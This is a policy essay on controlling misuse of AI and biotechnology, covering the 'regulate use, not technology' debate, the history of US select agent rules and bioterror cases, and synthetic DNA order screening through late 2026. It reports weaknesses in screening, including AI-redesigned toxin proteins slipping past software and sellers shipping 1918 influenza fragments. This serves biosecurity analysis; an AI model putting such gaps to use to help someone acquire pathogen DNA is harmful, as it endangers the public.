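Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are among the best-known defenders of leaving the technology alone and guarding against its misuse elsewhere. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, starts from the view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) summarises it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. People can therefore use the same model for good and bad ends. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that a model has too little context to tell a fraudster's email from a marketer's, so the main defences should be downstream of the model. Anderljung and Hazell make the same argument about spear phishing but did not extend its conclusion to toxin design.

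In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies that try to stop capable models from spreading are "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint. If one developer's safeguards fail, or someone releases an equally capable model without any, a policy that relies on restricting models offers no further protection. They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society. For example, a hospital that has patched its software is protected whichever model the attacker uses.

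In Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, written in early 2024, Dean Ball objects that controls on models cannot be enforced against people such as terrorists, who will not comply with safety standards. To keep biological models from them, he argues, a government would have to remove datasets, training software and open models from the internet, which would take something like China's national firewall. His example is CodonBERT, a model for designing genetic sequences that cost about $1,000 to train on a cloud service. Rules that apply only above a computing threshold would miss a model that small, and lowering the threshold would cover a great deal of ordinary science.

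Ball also doubted that language models helped attackers much. He cited a RAND experiment in which groups planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The model made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were. RAND published that result in January 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but Ball's argument about enforcement doesn't depend on it.

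Use rules also cover dangers that nobody has put on a list, an advantage that supporters of stricter pathogen laws acknowledged. Reynolds told the 1999 hearing about a hospital technician in Texas who spread *Shigella* bacteria on doughnuts and made 19 people ill, and about members of a cult in Oregon who contaminated salad bars with *Salmonella* and made hundreds ill. The CDC's list of dangerous agents included neither bacterium, because they are not highly lethal and laboratories handle them routinely. A rule based on intent applies to both without burdening those laboratories.

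"Regulate the use, not the technology" can mean two policies. One is to leave access open everywhere and punish people who do harm or plan it, roughly as federal law treated plague in 1995. The other is to leave AI models unregulated and control something else the attacker needs. Ball proposes mandatory screening of DNA orders, customer checks at data centres and automated laboratories, and limits on exporting DNA synthesis equipment. These are still provision controls, but on suppliers other than AI developers. They would stop Karl before he hurt anyone, which a pure use rule might not do, so evidence that one policy works is not evidence that the other does.

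### Whether intent offences and later barriers are enough

Reynolds made the main objection to a pure use rule, which is that a penalty after a mass killing comes too late. Shavell's points about limited assets and escape support this objection. AI adds a second irreversible step, the release of an open model. After that, policymakers may have no way to fix a problem, according to an article in Lawfare. Under a use rule, they would learn of the danger from the first serious misuse, when anyone who wanted the model could already have a copy.

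Intent offences answer part of this objection because they allow an arrest before the attack. The Patriots Council, Leahy and Le cases all ended in convictions although nobody had died from the poison. But the police still had to learn of the plots. A telephone operator raised the alarm about Harris, Leahy's relatives came forward after a shooting, and a friend looking after Levenderis's house called the fire department. These people had mostly come across a physical substance or the person handling it. Someone who only plans with an AI model gives outsiders much less to notice. The known cases are also a poor guide to how often detection works, because they would not include a plotter whom nobody reported.

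Even when someone reports a danger, intent may be missing or impossible to prove. A student at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh whose professors reported him admitted to homicidal thoughts but said he would not use ricin on anyone. The Justice Department announced a 40-month sentence for possessing the ricin. By then federal law also punished possession without a peaceful justification, an offence that the U.S. Code's *18 USC 175* now sets out alongside the original offence. His denial would have been a serious obstacle to convicting him under the 1990 version.

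The value of later barriers depends on what the attacker still has to do after using the model. A biological attacker needs materials and laboratory work, so several people may have a chance to stop him. A hacker may need only the code that the model has written and an internet connection. The remaining barrier is then the target's security, which defenders can improve by using AI themselves to find and repair flaws first. That works better for a company with a good security team than for a small hospital running old software that it can't easily replace.

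Narayanan and Kapoor's point about chokepoints is a good reason not to rely on model controls alone, but it doesn't show that those controls are useless when other defences are also in place. In their follow-up essay, they acknowledge that many readers, including Thompson, find their framework useful for thinking about the economy but remain unconvinced by their views on safety.

Waiting for misuse can also lead to worse laws. Roy Blunt, a member of the 1999 committee, wanted Congress to think in advance so that it would not have to write a "72-hour solution" after an attack. The Lawfare article describes a similar reaction in 2026, when American officials concluded from Anthropic's Mythos model that unrestricted releases carried security risks. Some suggested highly restrictive licensing, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett called for developers to prove models safe before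 release, as drug companies do with medicines. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to invest heavily in resilience now, because those that don't may later be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions on AI.

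## Pathogen rules: from transfer to possession

In two stages, Congress closed the gap that the plague and ricin cases had exposed. In 1996 it ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it regulated possession. For more than four years in between, federal law controlled transfers but not possession, which shows how much a control on supply can achieve by itself.

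### The transfer rule of 1997

The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Larry Wayne Harris's mail order of plague bacteria had prompted the requirement. The department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote the rule, which took effect on 15 April 1997. Stephen Ostroff, a CDC epidemiologist, explained the rule to the House Committee on Commerce at the May 1999 hearing.

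The rule covered about 40 viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory that wanted to send or receive one had to register with the CDC, and a laboratory official had to certify that the laboratory met the safety standards for containing that agent.

For each shipment, the laboratory requesting the agent filled in a form giving the amount, the proposed use and both parties' registration numbers. The official who signed it could not be directly involved in the work, so scientists could not approve their own orders. The sender checked that the recipient's registration was valid, and the CDC received a copy of the form. The recipient then had three working days to acknowledge the delivery. If no acknowledgment came, the CDC would contact the recipient, try to trace the package and alert the police or the FBI.

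These checks applied to laboratories but not to the people who worked in them. The FBI had no part in approving registrations, and the CDC did not ask it for background checks. The rule also did little to protect packages in transit. Ordinary couriers could carry them, and the CDC's requirements covered only the packaging.

By 17 May 1999, 123 facilities had registered. About 41% were academic, 36% private or commercial, and 23% governmental. Ostroff said that the facilities had reported almost 700 transfers and that no shipment had gone missing.

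### Who remained outside the transfer rule

Fred Upton, who chaired the hearing, described three ways to hold a select agent without the CDC knowing. A scientist could get it informally from a colleague, grow it from a natural source, or already have it when the rule took effect. Only the first broke the rule. Upton added that, as with the acid in Karl's garage, the authorities would struggle to prove even an illegal transfer unless they caught someone sending or receiving the agent.

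The rule also exempted clinical specimens sent for diagnosis. Committee member Richard Burr put the number of clinical laboratories at 150,000. These laboratories had to destroy any select agent they isolated, or send it to an approved repository, after the diagnosis. But no federal rule required laboratories to report a theft, and many might not have noticed one. Ronald Atlas, representing the American Society for Microbiology, said that most academic institutions had no central inventory. He had chaired a medical school department without knowing what it held.

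Upton thought the low number of registrations might be a sign of substantial non-compliance. About 120 facilities had registered, compared with an estimate of 200 to 300 made before the rule took effect. Ostroff put the likely total at 250 to 300.

But many of the unregistered laboratories may have had no duty to register, because an institution could lawfully keep its old stock without registering if it never shipped any of it. Atlas said his society's surveys suggested that about 300 institutions possessed select agents and that roughly half had registered. He said he knew of nobody breaking the rule and that a number of scientists had stopped exchanging samples.

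Dorothy Preslar of the Federation of American Scientists was less confident. She expected informal transfers to continue until scientists feared prosecution or dismissal, or accepted a responsibility to cooperate. She also thought compliance had improved after the government dropped a $13,000 fee, which was a lot for an academic laboratory sending a colleague one vial.

The CDC could not settle the question because it had no way to find facilities that did not register. It had inspected only 15 of the registered facilities. At one, which was growing large quantities of a disease-causing fungus for shipment, inspectors found unbalanced airflow and people walking through the corridors. The CDC suspended that facility's shipments.

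### The dispute over a possession rule

The Clinton administration had announced a crime bill that would make it an offence to possess biological agents without a peaceful purpose, or to possess select agents without registering. Most witnesses accepted that the law should cover possession, but they disagreed about who should enforce it and whom it should exclude.

The CDC did not want to police researchers. In written answers after the hearing, Ostroff said that it relied on voluntary help from outside researchers to investigate outbreaks, and that policing the same people could damage its scientific credibility. New duties would also take staff away from tracking disease. The microbiologists, however, wanted the CDC in charge because it understood their work, and they asked Congress to give it more money. Preslar suggested a very small biological counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

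Atlas's society supported a possession rule but wanted institutions, not individual scientists, to have the duty to register, because institutions could train staff and control access. It also worried that the law could catch people who unknowingly picked up soil containing anthrax or a dead mouse carrying hantavirus. It therefore wanted the rule to apply to cultures, meaning organisms that someone had grown or preserved, and to quantities of toxin.

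Background checks were more contentious. Committee member Bart Stupak said the FBI had suggested checking for mental instability, drug and alcohol problems, and financial trouble. Atlas objected most strongly to a ban on foreign nationals, who he said made up 25% to 30% of the graduate students working in laboratories. Some select agents cause diseases that are rare in the United States but common in those students' home countries, so a ban could exclude the researchers with the most reason to study them.

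Nancy Connell, a tuberculosis researcher, doubted that paperwork would drive scientists away. She thought a committed investigator would complete whatever the law required. Another committee member, Gene Green, questioned whether the checks would work, because many people who misuse pathogens have no prior criminal record.

### The offences created in 2001 and 2002

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Congress already had the 1999 proposals and enacted versions of two of them in the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October.

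The first offence is to knowingly possess a biological agent or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that a peaceful purpose such as research does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with life for the original offence. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant planned an attack, only that no peaceful purpose reasonably accounts for what he had. Harris would have found that harder to answer, because he had no suitable laboratory. The law excludes organisms in their natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted, which addresses much of the microbiologists' concern about accidental possession.

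The second offence bars "restricted persons" from possessing select agents for any purpose. Restricted persons include people convicted of or charged with a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. They also include foreigners who are in the country unlawfully and most nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. These restrictions on foreigners were much narrower than the ban on all foreign nationals that scientists had feared.

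The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required holders of select agents to register, and made it a crime to knowingly possess one without the required registration. This offence is the closest to Britain's rule on holding strong acid without a licence. The prosecutor must identify the agent, show that the defendant knew he had it, and prove that he was not registered.

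An offence of this kind depends on an accurate list. In *United States v. Gibbs* (2018), a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration because a series of amendments had left ricin outside the statute's definition of a select agent. Congress corrected the definition in 2019.

### How a laboratory gets permission

Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations carries out the 2002 Act for human pathogens. Its first version, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), replaced the 1997 transfer rule and took effect in February 2003. The Department of Agriculture wrote parallel rules for agents that threaten animals and plants. The two departments run the system together as the Federal Select Agent Program.

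Officials first have to decide which agents to list. For human pathogens, the law requires them to consider how an agent affects health, how contagious it is, how it reaches people, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. In 2002 the Department of Health and Human Services consulted scientists at 21 federal bodies. It left out yellow fever because an effective vaccine was available, and the hantaviruses that cause a severe lung disease partly because they are hard to grow. It kept monkeypox, despite an objection that the virus did not spread easily to people, because it resembled smallpox and was highly infectious as an aerosol. Some toxins are regulated only above a set quantity, and officials can exclude weakened strains that pose no severe threat. The list also covers genetic material that can produce a listed virus, which matters for ordering DNA.

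A university that wants to study plague names a responsible official, writes plans for safety, security and emergencies, trains its staff, and applies to register. The FBI conducts a security risk assessment of each person who will have access, which is an electronic search of records for anything that would make the applicant a restricted person. An approval lasts at most three years, after which the FBI repeats the check.

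If the university is approved, it can request vials from another laboratory, but the program must authorise the transfer before the sender ships them. The sender may supply only a registered recipient, so the rule combines a provision control with an acquisition control. The university must keep records, allow inspections and immediately report any theft, loss or release. Officials can suspend or revoke its registration, seek a fine, or tell the FBI about a possible crime.

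A hospital or other diagnostic laboratory that identifies a listed pathogen such as plague in a patient's sample is exempt from registration, but it must report the finding immediately. The 2002 rule gave the laboratory seven days to destroy the sample or transfer it to an eligible laboratory, and required it to record what it had done. The system therefore covers dangerous samples found in hospitals without registering about 150,000 laboratories that may never receive one. Approved medical products that contain a listed toxin are also exempt when used for their approved purpose.

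The latest annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people were approved to use select agents at the end of that year. During the year, officials carried out 196 inspections and authorised 231 transfers. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but they referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation.

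The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and barred 18 people whom the FBI identified as restricted. The most common reason was being in the country unlawfully, which applied to seven of them. These figures show that the check enforces the statutory bar, but not that it stopped an attack. Immigration status is poor evidence of what someone would do with a pathogen, and nobody knows how many dangerous people the check deterred from applying.

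The system is practical because there are few legitimate holders. Officials can inspect most of 230 organisations in a year, which would be impossible with millions of holders. Inspections also require follow-up. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

In Britain, Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires occupiers of premises to notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using a listed pathogen or toxin there. The duty also applied to stocks that laboratories held when the law took effect. The police can ask who has access and inspect the security arrangements. The Home Secretary can order improvements, exclude a particular person or require the occupier to dispose of the material. Breaking these duties without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Both the British and American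 systems depend on the holder coming forward. An American laboratory must then wait for approval, while a British one can generally go ahead once it has given notice, unless the authorities intervene. Notification delays legitimate laboratories less, but it relies on officials to spot problems when work may already have begun.

### What the rules cost researchers

Scientists had warned that strict controls would drive people out of the field. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias and colleagues, 2010) tested this by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws. It used publications on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control.

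They found no general withdrawal from the research. After 2002 the number of papers rose, more scientists published, and more organisations collaborated. Work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access. International collaboration grew on Ebola but shrank in the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Authors also entered and left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* research.

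The largest effect was on cost. Select agent research produced far fewer papers per million dollars of US funding, which Dias and colleagues estimated as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of doing the work. The rules could explain part of this, since guards, locks, training and record-keeping cost money without producing papers. But government spending on biodefence also rose sharply after the anthrax attacks. Some of it paid for new laboratories, and extra grants often produce fewer papers than the first ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from the rules. The new money may also have contributed to the growth in papers, hiding a deterrent effect of the rules.

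Publication counts also don't measure the legal risk to individual scientists. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock in response. Butler signed a statement saying that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said the agents had misled him. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 offences. A jury acquitted him of smuggling plague into the country and of lying to the FBI, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania with a misleading label and without the required export licence. The other 44 concerned clinical research payments that he had failed to share with his university.

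Butler received two years in prison. His convictions were mostly for financial offences, and the full possession regime had not yet taken effect when he reported the vials, so his case is weak evidence about that regime. But the case began when he told his university about a possible loss, as the regulations now require. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the Attorney General that the prosecution could discourage others from research on bioterrorism. The prosecution could also discourage scientists from promptly reporting missing vials.

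### The insider with permission

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the 2001 letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators linked the spores to a flask in his care, although a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

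If the FBI was right about Ivins, neither a transfer rule nor a possession rule would have stopped him, because he did not need a supplier and had a lawful reason to hold anthrax. The 2001 Act barred people who had certain convictions or had been formally committed to a mental institution, but neither applied to Ivins at the time of the attacks. He continued to work with dangerous pathogens for several years after the FBI's checks began in 2003. Green had described this kind of case in 1999, in which a person's record shows no warning signs. A panel of behavioural experts later found, however, that Ivins's psychiatric records contained information that should have disqualified him, but nobody had followed it up.

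The government responded by asking more about the people who handle the most dangerous agents. In a 2010 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the president told officials to identify a smaller Tier 1 group of agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. He also told them to consider shortening the full list, and the order noted concerns that the burden of compliance could discourage research.

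Regulations in 2012 created the tier, which includes anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. A laboratory that holds one of these must assess people's suitability before giving them access and continue to monitor it afterwards. It must also have a way for staff to report worrying behaviour by a colleague, stronger physical barriers and a prompt response to intruders.

This relies partly on the judgment of people who see a scientist at work and may notice things that a criminal record does not contain. But the base-rate problem remains, because wrongly flagging 1% of the 8,902 approved people would mean about 89 false alarms. Colleagues may also hesitate to report a friend whose career depends on access. A laboratory can rely less on these judgments by requiring two people to be present or tracking who opens each freezer. Those measures work less well for living material, because someone can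 remove a tiny amount, grow more elsewhere and leave the original vial in place.

### Agents and laboratories the rules miss

Forgotten material is a simpler problem. In 2014 government scientists clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The campus had no permission to hold smallpox, but people there had lost track of the vials rather than hidden them. Atlas had warned that academic departments could lose track of material in the same way.

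Such finds may be fairly common. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a secondary account of a federal notice, reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. Unlike the transfer rule, the possession rule covered these facilities, but it could not reveal what was in their freezers. This count does not separate innocent oversights from deliberate concealment, and it includes only material that someone found.

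Laboratories can also work with dangerous pathogens that are not on the list. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse housed an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits. The laboratory contained hundreds of mice and vials labeled with the names of infectious agents such as HIV and the malaria parasite.

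The case became public in 2023. CDC inspectors identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels but found no evidence of a select agent. A congressional committee criticised the CDC for not testing the samples and said that one freezer was labelled "Ebola". Prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, with selling misbranded medical devices and making false statements to regulators, but not with possessing pathogens.

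The 2001 offence of possession without a peaceful purpose also covers unlisted agents, but a company that makes diagnostic tests has an obvious peaceful reason to keep infectious samples. If it holds no listed agents, it does not have to register with the federal program, and its staff do not need FBI checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties apart from the select agent program.

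In early 2026 police and FBI agents searched a house in Las Vegas connected to Zhu and removed vials and containers of unidentified liquid for testing. Investigators could not tell from the search alone whether anyone had broken the select agent rules, because the duty to register depended on what the containers held.

Adding every infectious organism to the list would cover places like Reedley, but it would also put ordinary research on HIV and malaria under rules designed for anthrax. A lighter rule would require private laboratories to tell the authorities where they are and which infectious agents they keep, without an FBI check of every employee. This would give inspectors a reason to visit and make an undeclared laboratory unlawful whatever its purpose. But it would not reveal a laboratory whose owner chose not to declare it, and in Reedley the authorities learned of the warehouse only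 because an officer noticed a hose.

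## Synthetic DNA: duties on sellers and duties on buyers

The rules on pathogens assume that a dangerous organism comes from an existing stock, such as a laboratory freezer or an infected animal. Someone who can have its DNA made to order may not need that stock. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically made genetic material. DiEuliis (2017), in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, warned that a malicious person could do the same with other pathogens, using sequences publicly available online.

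Made-to-order DNA weakens the transfer rule most. The buyer doesn't need a registered laboratory to ship a pathogen, so federal officials have no transfer to authorise. The possession rule still covers a virus on the select agent list, but someone who makes one in secret won't register it. Turning DNA into a working virus takes skill and equipment, so a buyer who has the DNA is still far from having a weapon. But the company that receives the order may be the only outsider who sees what the buyer wants to make.

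### From an order to a parcel

Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from the virus she studies. She uploads the sequence as a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The company starts with sequence screening, in which software checks the string stretch by stretch for matches to known pathogens or toxins. A matching stretch is called a sequence of concern. Under the 2024 federal screening framework, sellers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

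A match may mean little, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The framework therefore let sellers exempt sequences that formally count as a concern but pose no known risk. For other matches, the seller screens the customer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, explains that the company completes this check before deciding whether to make the DNA.

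Mara's publications and a call to her university's safety office would probably clear her. Guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the federal health department's preparedness agency, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and recording each transfer, which would include any colleague she plans to pass the DNA to. Karl, the would-be attacker of the earlier examples, might order the same gene and claim to work in Mara's department. Checking the sequence wouldn't distinguish his order from hers, but a call to the safety office could reveal that he doesn't work there.

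The seller can then make the DNA, ask for more information, or refuse the order and report it. Gammack concedes that these decisions can depend on subjective judgment, so two companies may treat the same customer differently. He wants standards that an auditor could check.

### From resemblance to function

Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Sellers and the government soon disagreed about how to read the results. Federal guidance in 2010 favoured a "Best Match" method, which automatically classified an order by its single closest match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had a person review the whole list of matches. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to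 Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* notes that the federal method examined sequences at a finer resolution and had clearer criteria, but was limited by relying on one match.

Both methods look for similarity to entries in a database, so they can miss a sequence that does the same damage but comes from an unlisted organism, or from no natural organism at all. Guidance from the federal health department (HHS, 2023) said that screening should expand to cover all sequences recognised as contributing to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effect. Sellers would then have to check a sequence's function as well as its origin.

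Function is harder to judge than resemblance. A gene may help one bacterium cause disease and do nothing harmful in another, and the functions of many genes remain unstudied. A broad definition would flag much ordinary research, while a narrow one would miss the unfamiliar sequences that the change is meant to catch.

Under the 2024 framework, screening was to expand on 13 October 2026. It would cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity even if they came from unlisted organisms, and the length to be checked would fall from 200 nucleotides to 50. Ram (2026) reported in Law360 on 2 October, with eleven days left, that the government had promised guidance before the deadline to make the new standard workable but had not issued it.

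They also had reason to doubt that the framework would last. It worked through research funding, and from 26 April 2025 federal agencies were to require the scientists they funded to buy only from sellers who declared that they followed it (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Customers*, 2025). Nine days later, an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order did not expressly cancel the old version (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late and 23 days after the functional standard was due to begin.

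### The federal policy of November 2026

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires federally funded buyers to use sellers that carry out screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grant holder, must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers" when purchasing synthetic DNA, RNA or the machines that make them.

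To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could simply declare that it complied.

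The penalties fall mainly on people who receive federal money. A violation can immediately end their funding and bar them from more for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control their purchasing, even for laboratories that spend very little on DNA.

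This is a duty on the buyer, but it differs from the acid licence that Britain requires of Ilse, the printmaker. To get that licence, a buyer must be judged safe to supply, whereas the federal policy only requires buyers to use an approved seller, who then makes that check. A bioterrorist is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy is meant to reach him indirectly, by making certification worthwhile for sellers who want universities' business.

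The indirect effect is limited because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no duty under the policy, and neither do sellers who serve only them. A company that serves both markets may screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires it to. Under the policy, officials should encourage screening of all orders, but it gives them no way to enforce this. The executive order had called for both enforcement and action to extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and the new policy does much more to provide enforcement than to extend screening.

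The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI adds that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding and that a later administration can rewrite the policy.

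### Laws that would bind the seller

Two bills in Congress would put the duty on sellers, whoever their customers are. One is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, introduced on 29 January 2026 and backed by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require sellers to screen both orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The duty would cover every company selling to customers in the United States, with audits and adversarial tests (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The maximum penalties would be $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to an article hostile to the bill (Fleetwood, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, 2026).

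A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

A third bill takes a lighter approach, which the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards. The bill reached the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Better standards would help companies that already want to screen, but a seller could still ignore them.

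Support for a binding duty is unusually broad. An open letter of 3 June 2026 asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, arguing that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from making biological weapons. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The AI executives were asking for a duty on another industry, which would put little burden on their own companies. But *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, even though their companies would have to do the screening and record-keeping.

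California acted before Congress when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. The law forbids companies to make covered synthetic DNA in California, or sell it to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and say so on a public website. The same rule applies to manufacturers of DNA-making machines. The law expressly does not regulate customers (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the date CalChamber (2026) gives for ordinary bills signed this year.

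California's law makes the framework's guidance binding by treating "should" as "must" wherever it applies to sellers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $5,000 for each day of a violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost a company about $1.8 million, far more than the £100,000 screening system in the earlier example. But the law sets up no testing programme like NIST's, so enforcement depends on the Attorney General learning that a company's public statement is false.

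California also adopted a fixed version of a document that the federal government has since replaced. Later federal revisions do not apply under state law unless the legislature adopts them. The provisions due on 13 October 2026, including the functional standard, do not take effect there until 13 October 2027. For most of 2027, a seller could therefore comply with California law by using the older test of resemblance while preparing for a different federal standard.

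Other governments are considering how far to bind sellers. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require sellers in the European Union to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep access to the American market. That incentive would not affect foreign sellers with no American customers.

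### Tests of software and sellers

How much a duty to screen achieves depends on how well companies screen, and published tests have found weaknesses in both the software and its use. In a project led from Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). They ran more than 70,000 of the resulting sequences through four screening programs, which did not reliably catch them. After developers updated their software, it detected on average about 97% of the versions most likely to have kept their harmful function. The researchers estimated this likelihood by computer and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have worked.

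A test of companies gave a much worse result. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 sellers had supplied them with DNA fragments from the 1918 influenza virus. The sellers had no legal duty to refuse, but the test shows that a company can have screening software and still ship something it should have questioned. Because the test involved one buyer with one set of orders, it doesn't mean that companies miss 95% of dangerous orders in general.

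Neither result is a good guide to how the system will perform in 2027. NIST has not yet tested suppliers under the new policy, and AI is getting better at both designing and detecting sequences. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes DNA screening, but they acknowledge in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further updates.

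### A buyer who can choose the seller

Good software at most companies still leaves a large gap if some companies use none. Suppose that 80% of sellers screen and that each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders. A malicious buyer who picks a seller at random has a 20% chance of finding one that doesn't screen, and a further 8% chance of finding one that screens but misses the order:

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.28

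He gets the DNA 28% of the time. If he knows which sellers don't screen, he gets it every time.

Most of the 28% comes from sellers that don't screen. If the other sellers improved their detection rate from 90% to 99%, the figure would fall to 20.8%. If half of the non-screening sellers instead began screening at the ordinary 90% detection rate, it would fall to 19%. Neither change would stop the informed buyer. This is the main argument for a duty on every seller, because a duty on funded buyers leaves a lawful market for companies that don't screen.

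Refusals also need consequences for the buyer. If each attempt is independent, a buyer who chooses blindly but can try three sellers has about a 63% chance of success. If the first refusal led the police to him, his chance would stay at 28%. Under the new federal policy, verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and sellers will report concerns they cannot resolve. These reports help only if someone follows them up quickly.

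Monrad and colleagues have set targets for 2030 that resemble these figures. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of companies to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The second target is a share of companies, so meeting it wouldn't mean that each company catches 90% of the dangerous sequences ordered from it. They also want policies and disclosures to leave malicious buyers too uncertain to identify the weak sellers easily.

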